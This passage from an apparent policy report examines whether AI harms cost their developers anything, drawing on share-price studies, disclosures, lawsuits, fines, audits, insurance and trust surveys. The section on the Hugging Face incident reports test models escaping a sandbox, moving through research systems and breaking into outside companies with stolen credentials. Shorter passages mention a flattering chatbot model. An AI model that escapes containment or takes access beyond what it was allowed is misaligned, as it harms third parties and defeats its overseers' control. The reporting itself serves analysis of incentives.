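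An event study may also miss a loss at a large company, even one big enough to pay for a good deal of mitigation. A scandal that destroys $500 million of future profit would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by only 0.05%, a change that ordinary daily share price movements would hide.

Researchers also need to know when investors learned of the harm. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with securities filings, companies disclosed only 33 in the filings. Researchers usually have to take the date from news reports and court records, which may appear long after the harm. An event study around the date of Bowen Wan's death would have found no investor reaction even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because her parents did not sue until eight months later.

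### What share prices have shown

In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) used an event study to test whether investors worry about AI harms before they happen. The event was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made the promise and dangers of the technology more obvious. They measured how well companies manage social risks using ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record. The scores dated from before the release, so the release could not have influenced them.

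In the two weeks after the release, the fifth of companies with the lowest scores had abnormal returns of about −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest scores gained about 1%. The gap of roughly 4 percentage points was wider among companies with more exposure to AI and came mainly from the social part of the score, particularly privacy and data security.

Ceccarelli and Wang explain this with a model in which the probability of a harmful event is

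p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the probability for a company that uses no AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, s is how well it manages social risks, and η sets how much AI adds to the danger. Both z and s range from 0 to 1. Because (1 − s) is squared, improvement helps most when a company manages these risks badly. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers (1 − s)² by 0.28, but raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.12. Share prices fitted this pattern. The lowest-scoring fifth of companies did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, but the higher-scoring companies differed little.

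Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for the low-scoring companies, but options that insure against a collapse in their share prices became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand a higher return for holding these shares. The increase need not have been large. If a company earns the same profit forever and investors raise the return they require from 10% to 10.4%, its shares lose nearly 4% of their value.

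Low-scoring companies fell behind again after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a year later. Yet over 2023 and 2024, among heavy users of AI, an investor who bought the low-scoring companies and bet against the high-scoring ones would have gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang see this gain as a reward for bearing risk, but the low-scoring companies may instead have done better than anyone expected. Either way, a manager who ignored the warning of 2022 could have pointed to excellent returns two years later.

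Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies from the study because they wanted to examine firms that adopt AI rather than those that develop it. The study therefore supports the claim that investors penalise deployers they expect to cause harm, but it does not measure what happens to a developer that has already caused harm.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied actual incidents. They found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% among five US financial companies, and a loss of 0.13% over three days for the financial industry as a whole. If a 21% loss were typical, almost any mitigation would be worthwhile.

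The 21.04% average loss covers only five companies, so one company could dominate it. For example, four losses of 6.3% and one of 80% would produce the same average, and a company that lost 80% might have had other troubles at the time, such as bad loans or a weak balance sheet. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the affected companies had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without incidents. The incidents may have hurt these companies, but it is equally plausible that struggling companies run their AI systems badly. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the incidents that attract enough attention to enter such a study may be unusually serious.

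Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk behind it. Investors may have lowered the share price when they read the disclosure, or they may have treated the incident as normal because the company had warned them. The second explanation is worse for potential victims, since a company could then limit the fall in its share price by adding a paragraph to its annual report without making its product safer. Company size may also explain the finding, because companies that disclose more tend to be very large, and an incident of a given size barely moves their share price.

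Investors may be reacting partly to the prospect of new rules. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) compares share returns with news about different types of AI risk, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. At least one type affects returns, but investors do not price all types alike. One news measure closely tracked stories about governance and regulation, and high values tended to indicate more attention from policymakers and less uncertainty about policy. Another combined stories about lost jobs, inequality and environmental damage, whose effects on companies may cancel out. For example, shareholders may welcome a company's decision to replace staff with software even though it may harm the staff.

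None of this research covers a company whose main business is developing frontier AI, because until recently none was publicly traded. According to The Paypers, Anthropic became the first to list, on 19 November 2026. Researchers will need months of ordinary trading before they can estimate the shares' expected return, and the price may be too volatile for them to detect the effect of anything but a major scandal. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed the first day 17% above it. Two weeks earlier, the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 6.4% in one day, and since early October prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably. If Jiang and colleagues' finding applies here, that warning may soften investors' response to the company's next incident.

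### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Mondaq, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and ran the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited network access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox's software, got out and moved through OpenAI's research systems. Around 11 July, they began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They used stolen login details and more unknown flaws, apparently in search of information about the test.

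Hugging Face detected the intrusion two or three days later, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days. The models had also gained access to a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

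The incident is a borderline example of present-day harm because it began in a test rather than in a product in use. It is still a good case for studying reputational penalties because the harm was public, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the victims had no part in the test. The economist Alex Tabarrok called such costs to third parties "a classic externality".

The public response from other companies was mild. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Much of the industry turned to a separate debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Within a week, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which OpenAI signed after it was published.

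OpenAI's own decisions nevertheless caused it considerable delay and expense. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The break-in was not the only reason, because OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. It estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

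More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI again halted training of its newest models and began an extensive review of their past activity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked during the training of frontier models. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

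OpenAI spent money on mitigation by pausing training and chose to forgo revenue by cancelling a release, which is different from suffering a reputational penalty. It may have acted because it feared losing customers, because it feared regulators, or because its managers were alarmed by what the models had done. The pauses show that harm to outsiders can lead a developer to change its behaviour at considerable expense, but they don't show which of these motives led OpenAI to act.

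### Why growth can hide a penalty

OpenAI's customers kept buying. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which began ten days before the break-in. That was nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, a person familiar with the figures told Bloomberg.

Investors also stayed with OpenAI, which by November was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its previous round. The clearest sign of trouble was its stock market listing, which many had expected in the autumn but OpenAI has delayed until 2027. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns, though falling technology shares would have been a reason to wait anyway. The delay could be expensive for a company that needs so much capital.

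A company's revenue can rise even when an incident has cost it a lot of sales. If OpenAI's revenue would have grown by 60% in that quarter without the break-in, it would have reached about $10.7 billion. The incident would then have cost the company nearly $700 million in sales in three months, even though the quarter's revenue was still a record. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could see that loss in the accounts.

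The reported revenue figures for OpenAI are too rough to show whether the incident affected sales. In late September, press reports put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but documents for its backers gave a figure close to $50 billion. Business Today attributes the gap to investors applying methods suited to Anthropic's accounts. Hürriyet Daily News relays another explanation, that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. A gap of about $20 billion could hide any plausible effect of the incident.

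To measure the penalty, a researcher must estimate what would have happened without the incident. The obvious comparison is with Anthropic, whose revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. But Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140% in the quarter before, while OpenAI's business showed signs of speeding up. Taken at face value, these trends would imply that the Hugging Face break-in helped OpenAI.

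Price cuts and new models are a better explanation. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison because news of rogue models may have made some of its own customers more cautious. If so, comparing the two companies would miss the part of the penalty that both suffered.

Customer records would allow a much better test. Suppose that after 21 July OpenAI's renewal rate fell from 95% to 88% among customers in banking and health care, who probably care most about security, and from 94% to 91% among its other customers. The first fall is 4 points larger, which is an estimate of the extra business OpenAI lost in banking and health care because of the incident. Running the same calculation on a rival's records would show whether banks and hospitals were cutting back on AI in general. But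 the developers hold these records and have little reason to publish evidence that a scandal hurt them.

### Naming companies in public

The best-known case of measured improvement after bad publicity involves face analysis, software that guesses a person's gender or other traits from a photograph. A 2018 audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had narrowed the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this result as evidence that publicity can give companies a reason to reduce harm. They also cite a finding that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

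Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and both systems still made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, these two companies should have improved too. There is no such comparison for the Hugging Face incident. The evidence is limited because it covers only five companies, and the three named ones may have had better engineers or newer data. The named companies also knew how the first audit had tested them.

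The companies improved their products even though nobody had shown that the audit had lost them any customers. Embarrassment, or fear of how buyers might react, was apparently enough. It also helped that the fault was easy to measure and that fixing it made the products better. By contrast, auditors studying flattery by a chatbot would first have to define it, and reducing it might make the chatbot less popular.

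The improvement did not spread to all software that works with faces. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which check whether two photographs show the same person. Most made false matches more often for some groups than others, and the rate for Asian and African American faces was often 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms had only small gaps between groups.

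## Which harms become costs to the developer

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ corrected their software after a well-publicised audit, even though the people it had failed were mostly not their customers. Few victims benefit from such an audit. Research on other industries suggests that a company that harms people it does no business with loses little beyond what the law makes it pay.

### Polluters and banks

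Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that had broken environmental rules. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they ran an event study on the first press reports of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. When the first report was of an allegation, the company's shares fell by 1.69% on average.

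Part of such a fall reflects the legal costs that shareholders expect the company to pay. In the cases with penalty data, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and clean-up and compliance averaged $93.6 million. Subtracting the expected legal costs from the loss in market value leaves the reputational penalty. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses $169 million when the news breaks, and investors expect legal costs of $134 million. The reputational penalty is then $35 million, about a fifth of the loss. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, Karpoff and colleagues also estimated the reputational share at about a fifth, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine was larger, whatever kind of damage the company had done. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that legal penalties discipline polluters and that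 reputational losses add little.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational penalty for more recent violations either. By contrast, Mirova notes that in earlier research, lost reputation made up more than 90% of what fraud cost a company, because the victims were people it traded with.

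*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares harm to customers with harm to outsiders. It relies on an unusual British practice. Until early 2011, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence and the fine together, so investors learned everything on one day. Private lawsuits rarely followed. From 341 enforcement cases, the study kept 40 that involved listed companies and had no known leaks or other news that could confuse the result.

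In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. These companies' shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14, the company had harmed people who did no business with it, for example by neglecting its checks against money laundering. Those companies' shares rose by 0.24%, which is not statistically different from zero. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

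A customer who learns that a bank sells unsuitable products will expect better terms or go elsewhere, so the bank's future profit falls. News that a bank has laundered money gives customers no such reason to leave, because it does not affect them, and the victims have no business with the bank to withdraw.

Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest penalty. Judging from the published figures, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so harm to outsiders could cost a company 1% of its value. Most of the companies were also financial firms, which depend heavily on trust, and weak checks on money laundering shock people less than a death. Still, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant and is consistent with the research on pollution.

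In AI, a user misled by a chatbot resembles the bank's customer, and a woman whose photo strangers alter with an image tool to make her appear nude resembles the outsider. The line is not always clear. Parents who pay for ChatGPT may cancel after reading about harm to another family's child, because they can imagine the same happening to their own. A VoxEU column on the British results argues that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders, because such harm damages a firm's reputation so little.

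### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose their material risks. If a company expects a harm to bring lawsuits, fines or lost sales large enough to matter to investors, its filings should mention that harm. Allmendinger and colleagues used this rule to test which AI harms companies treat as financial risks.

The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, fraud or false information. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and mostly agreed with the model.

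They then compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with the company's next regular filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of harm and did so again afterwards. Alphabet did not warn investors, before or after, about the type of harm that Google's search changes did to independent media in Turkey.

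Only 1,901 incidents had suitable filings both before and after. The company disclosed the type of risk both times in 845 of them, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. In the remaining 950, half of the total, it never disclosed that type of risk.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, in which software makes mistakes, breaks down or lets attackers in, but only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Coverage of discrimination and privacy incidents fell in between, at less than half. People who suffer discrimination can complain, claim compensation or stop using the service, but a citizen who is slightly worse informed because a newspaper lost its readers rarely has these options against the company responsible.

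A low overall rate of risk disclosure does not seem to explain why companies disclose so few harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have warned of the relevant risk in earlier filings for 29% of the harms to society, but they had done so for only 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its harms to society.

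Company size may explain some of the other omissions. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. An injury to one warehouse worker may not matter to investors in a company that large.

The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, because incidents of a disclosed type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The number of incidents of an undisclosed type hardly changed, at about 25 to 35 a quarter. Companies started to mention many more AI risks after the release of ChatGPT, but Allmendinger and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the release from that of new regulation. Filings still missed 96% of harm to society from 2024 onwards.

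A warning may also contain little information. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only about 1% of incidents led the company to add anything specific about what had happened. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents that involved unsafe or unreliable systems, the warnings named only the company as a victim, mentioning liability, fines or lost revenue but not the people whom the system might hurt.

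OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the comparison because neither had to file these reports during the period. The gap is serious because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains how such large companies can stay private. A company once had to register with the US regulator when it had 500 shareholders on record. A 2012 law raised the threshold to 2,000 and excluded employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money also counts as only one shareholder. Anthropic now has to disclose its material risks because it has listed, but OpenAI does not.

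Filings are also an imperfect record of cost. A company may pay a settlement that is too small to mention, or warn of a harm that never costs it anything. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell whether a harm missing from the filings cost the company little or was expensive but the company did not disclose it.

### From complaint to product change

Lawsuits show more directly how a victim can make a developer pay. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, film characters or companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy,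 2026) reports that she alleged the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm.

Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports that, according to Garcia's complaint, the app was rated for ages 12 and older until August 2024. The change apparently came two months before she sued but six months after her son's death, and the company may already have expected a claim.

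Character.AI made larger changes later. It announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after a second lawsuit, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free speech grounds, so the company faced a possible trial. That autumn it said it would no longer let under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The law centre behind the cases soon announced that it had agreed in principle to settle all its claims against Character.AI, but the terms remain secret.

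The company thus went furthest once it was in the most legal danger. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since the press and politicians were also putting pressure on it, but they helped create some of that pressure. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the cases prompted California's legislators to pass new bills on chatbots. The families' lawyers later praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps", but this is weak evidence that the steps work, because the lawyers had just settled with the company and had reasons to be polite.

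Disney got Character.AI to make a change much more easily. In 2025 it sent a letter demanding that the company remove chatbots that imitated Elsa, Darth Vader and other Disney characters, and the company did. Like the people in deepfakes, Disney was not a customer, but it had a legal right that it could easily prove and the money to enforce it. Garcia, by contrast, had to establish that a chatbot contributed to a death and that the law held its maker responsible. Harm to an outsider can therefore quickly become a cost to the developer if the outsider has a strong claim.

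Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its court filing, the company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also mentions its difficulty in earning revenue. It had lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Legal costs and the loss of teenage users must have hurt the company, but nobody outside it can say how much, so the bankruptcy does not prove that harming children ruins a company.

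Bankruptcy also limits what victims can recover. Character.AI owes more than $50 million, and Disney has opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million. If that were all the money available, creditors would receive at most 40 cents for each dollar owed, before lawyers' fees. This limit weakens the deterrent for any small developer, because a start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than $20 million, whether it does $30 million of harm or $3 billion. Families who sued Character.AI could also pursue Google, which had far more money, but most victims of a failed start-up will have no wealthy second defendant.

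OpenAI made at least one important change before anyone had sued it over a death. It withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Many customers could see the flattery for themselves, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act at once.

OpenAI strengthened its protections for teenagers mainly after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, adding parental controls and limits on discussing suicide. It later retired GPT-4o, the model involved in that lawsuit, though possibly more because newer models were available than because of litigation.

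These changes have not ended OpenAI's legal trouble. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports another mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The state attorneys general who are also suing OpenAI have far more resources than a grieving family. Both companies may have already been preparing the changes they made after being sued. Internal emails could settle the question, and lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders get to read them.

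### Fines

Legal payments can be added to the earlier condition for a one-year lapse. Let L be the fine or damages that the developer pays if somebody discovers the harm. Mitigation then pays if

d × (s × M/r + L) ≥ C

The impatient developer in the earlier example skipped a $10 million mitigation because, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, its expected loss was at most $8 million. A $20 million fine would raise the expected loss to $10 million, just enough to make the mitigation worthwhile. If the victims are outsiders and no customers leave, s is zero, and the fine would have to be $100 million to have the same effect.

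European fines can be that large. Allmendinger and colleagues list the maximum amounts:

| Law | Who or what it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online services | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

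The highest fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of yearly revenue, or $3.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but they apply only to a short list of banned practices, such as exploiting a child's vulnerability in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Most other breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of revenue. For start-ups and other small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher, which protects them from fines that could ruin them but also weakens the deterrent. Regulators also have to discover and prove a breach, and they seldom impose the maximum.

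US states have relied more on fixed sums and private lawsuits. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a breach claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York requires similar safeguards, and its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that lacks them. That is about $5.5 million a year, a large sum for a start-up but a small one for OpenAI.

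Fixed damages have the most effect when a company has harmed many people slightly. Illinois lets people sue a company that collects their facial data without consent, and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a single tagged photograph, but a million people with $1,000 claims have a case worth $1 billion. Few users would have left Facebook over this harm, but its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $650 million to settle such a case. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the settlement.

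### Audits

A mandatory audit can turn a harm into a cost before anybody sues, because the company must pay someone to look for the fault. This raises d in the condition. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the reports may lead to fines without customers learning of the incidents.

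New York City employers may use software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The rule helps rejected applicants, who otherwise have little chance of learning that the software was at fault. The fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The rule applies to employers, so it affects the software's developer only when employers demand a product that will pass the audit.

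An audit finds only the harms the auditor measures, so a test that compares how often software selects men and women will not reveal that the software rejects people with disabilities.

### Insurance

Insurance turns a possible future payment into a yearly bill. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $100 million, an insurer needs about $1 million a year to cover the risk, plus its own costs and profit. A filter that halves the chance saves the developer roughly $500,000 a year in premiums if the insurer can tell that the filter works. If the insurer can't tell, the developer pays the same premium with or without the filter, and insurance weakens its incentive to install one because the insurer will pay for the harm.

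Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm connected with generative AI from ordinary liability cover. An exclusion gives a well-funded developer a stronger reason to prevent such harm, but a poorly funded one may go without cover, and its victims may then receive nothing.

Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system in a kind of private audit. Such cover suits a business whose customer assistant gives wrong answers, because the insurer can test how often that happens. Insurers have much more difficulty setting a premium for a rare death after months of conversation, because there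 are few past cases to estimate the odds from.

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If Turkish media outlets have no legal claim against Google for the readers they lost when it changed its search engine, an insurer has no reason to charge Google more for making that change.

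## Whether the work earns trust and teaches lessons that last

Reducing a harm may be worthwhile even if no customer, court or insurer penalizes the developer for it, if the work prepares the developer for long-term risks. Proponents expect the work to bring credibility, lessons from real use, and methods that still help with more capable systems. Some evidence supports each expectation, though little of it comes from direct tests.

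### Trust in AI companies

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The survey found that 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 8% had quite a bit of confidence or more.

Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of that question. Because 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% don't have much confidence in the companies that make them, at least 8% of adults, or about 20 million people, must be in both groups. Growing use therefore doesn't show that people will believe what a developer says about risk.

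Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years. Young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. Based on its interviews, YouGov says Americans want AI that earns trust "through proof rather than hype". If people mean this, a developer's record should matter. But questions about companies in general cannot show whether people trust a careful developer more than a careless one.

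The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades for current harms cover safety tests, privacy, the handling of incidents and military use. The grades for existential safety cover plans, monitoring and research aimed at the largest risks, such as human extinction. The last column gives the share of US adults who told Pew they used each company's chatbot.

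| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | US adults using its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | 6% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 44% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 24% |
| Z.ai | C− | F | no figure |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | no figure |
| Meta | D− | F | 14% |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | no figure |
| xAI | F | F | 8% |
| Mistral | F | F | no figure |

In Pew's survey, slightly more Americans used xAI's Grok than Anthropic's Claude, although the experts gave xAI the lowest grade for current harms and Anthropic the highest. People may choose a chatbot for its price, or because it comes with an app they already have. Pew finished the survey days before the boycott of ChatGPT, which brought Claude many new users.

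The grades are only a rough guide to practice. The institute campaigns on large-scale risks. It relies mainly on public information, so a company that does good work in private may get a poor grade. It also admits that its measures of current harm leave out a lot, including wrongful deaths and the loss of users' independent judgement. One of its experts called the measures "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

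The experts also compared companies' statements with their actions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI's leaders made reassuring statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. A government that tracked these changes would have reason to put less trust in a company's next promise, even if that company had treated its users well.

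Reputation can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's score differed by 1 point between the two groups. Supporters of both parties were judging the same OpenAI, so politics probably explains much of the gap.

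### Whether a good record makes warnings believable

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a developer's conduct on present-day harm makes people believe its warnings about long-term risks. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could tell half of the participants that a developer had withdrawn a harmful product within days, and the other half that it had denied the harm for a year. Everyone would then read the same warning from the developer that its next model was too dangerous to build. The difference in support for a pause between the two groups would measure the effect of the better record. Officials would be the most useful participants, because they would have to act on a real warning.

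Available evidence suggests that people can take a warning seriously even if they don't trust the person who gives it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Elon Musk's warnings about AI made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. His company, xAI, received the lowest grade for current harms. But the respondents may have known little about xAI's record or feared AI before they read the question. An official who had dealt with the company over altered photographs of women might react differently.

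Even with a good record, a developer would still face the suspicion that its warnings serve its own interests. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that when executives describe AI as immensely powerful, they reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money. A developer can better answer this suspicion by giving something up. OpenAI lost sales when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which made its concerns about the model harder to dismiss as advertising.

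Even people who believe a warning may not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A developer that wants public support for a pause may therefore need more than credibility.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present-day harm

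Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction feared it would draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

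One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

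The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on people's ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many effects that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
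|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests that existential threats distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential threats expected immediate harms to have less impact, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. The headlines did increase people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment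 and 0.25 in the third. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, cites it as an example of a general rule that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. The first experiment fits this rule, but the other increases in the table could easily be due to chance.

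Participants gave their ratings after reading a few headlines, and a person can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them, as a legislative committee with time for only one hearing must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the study counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

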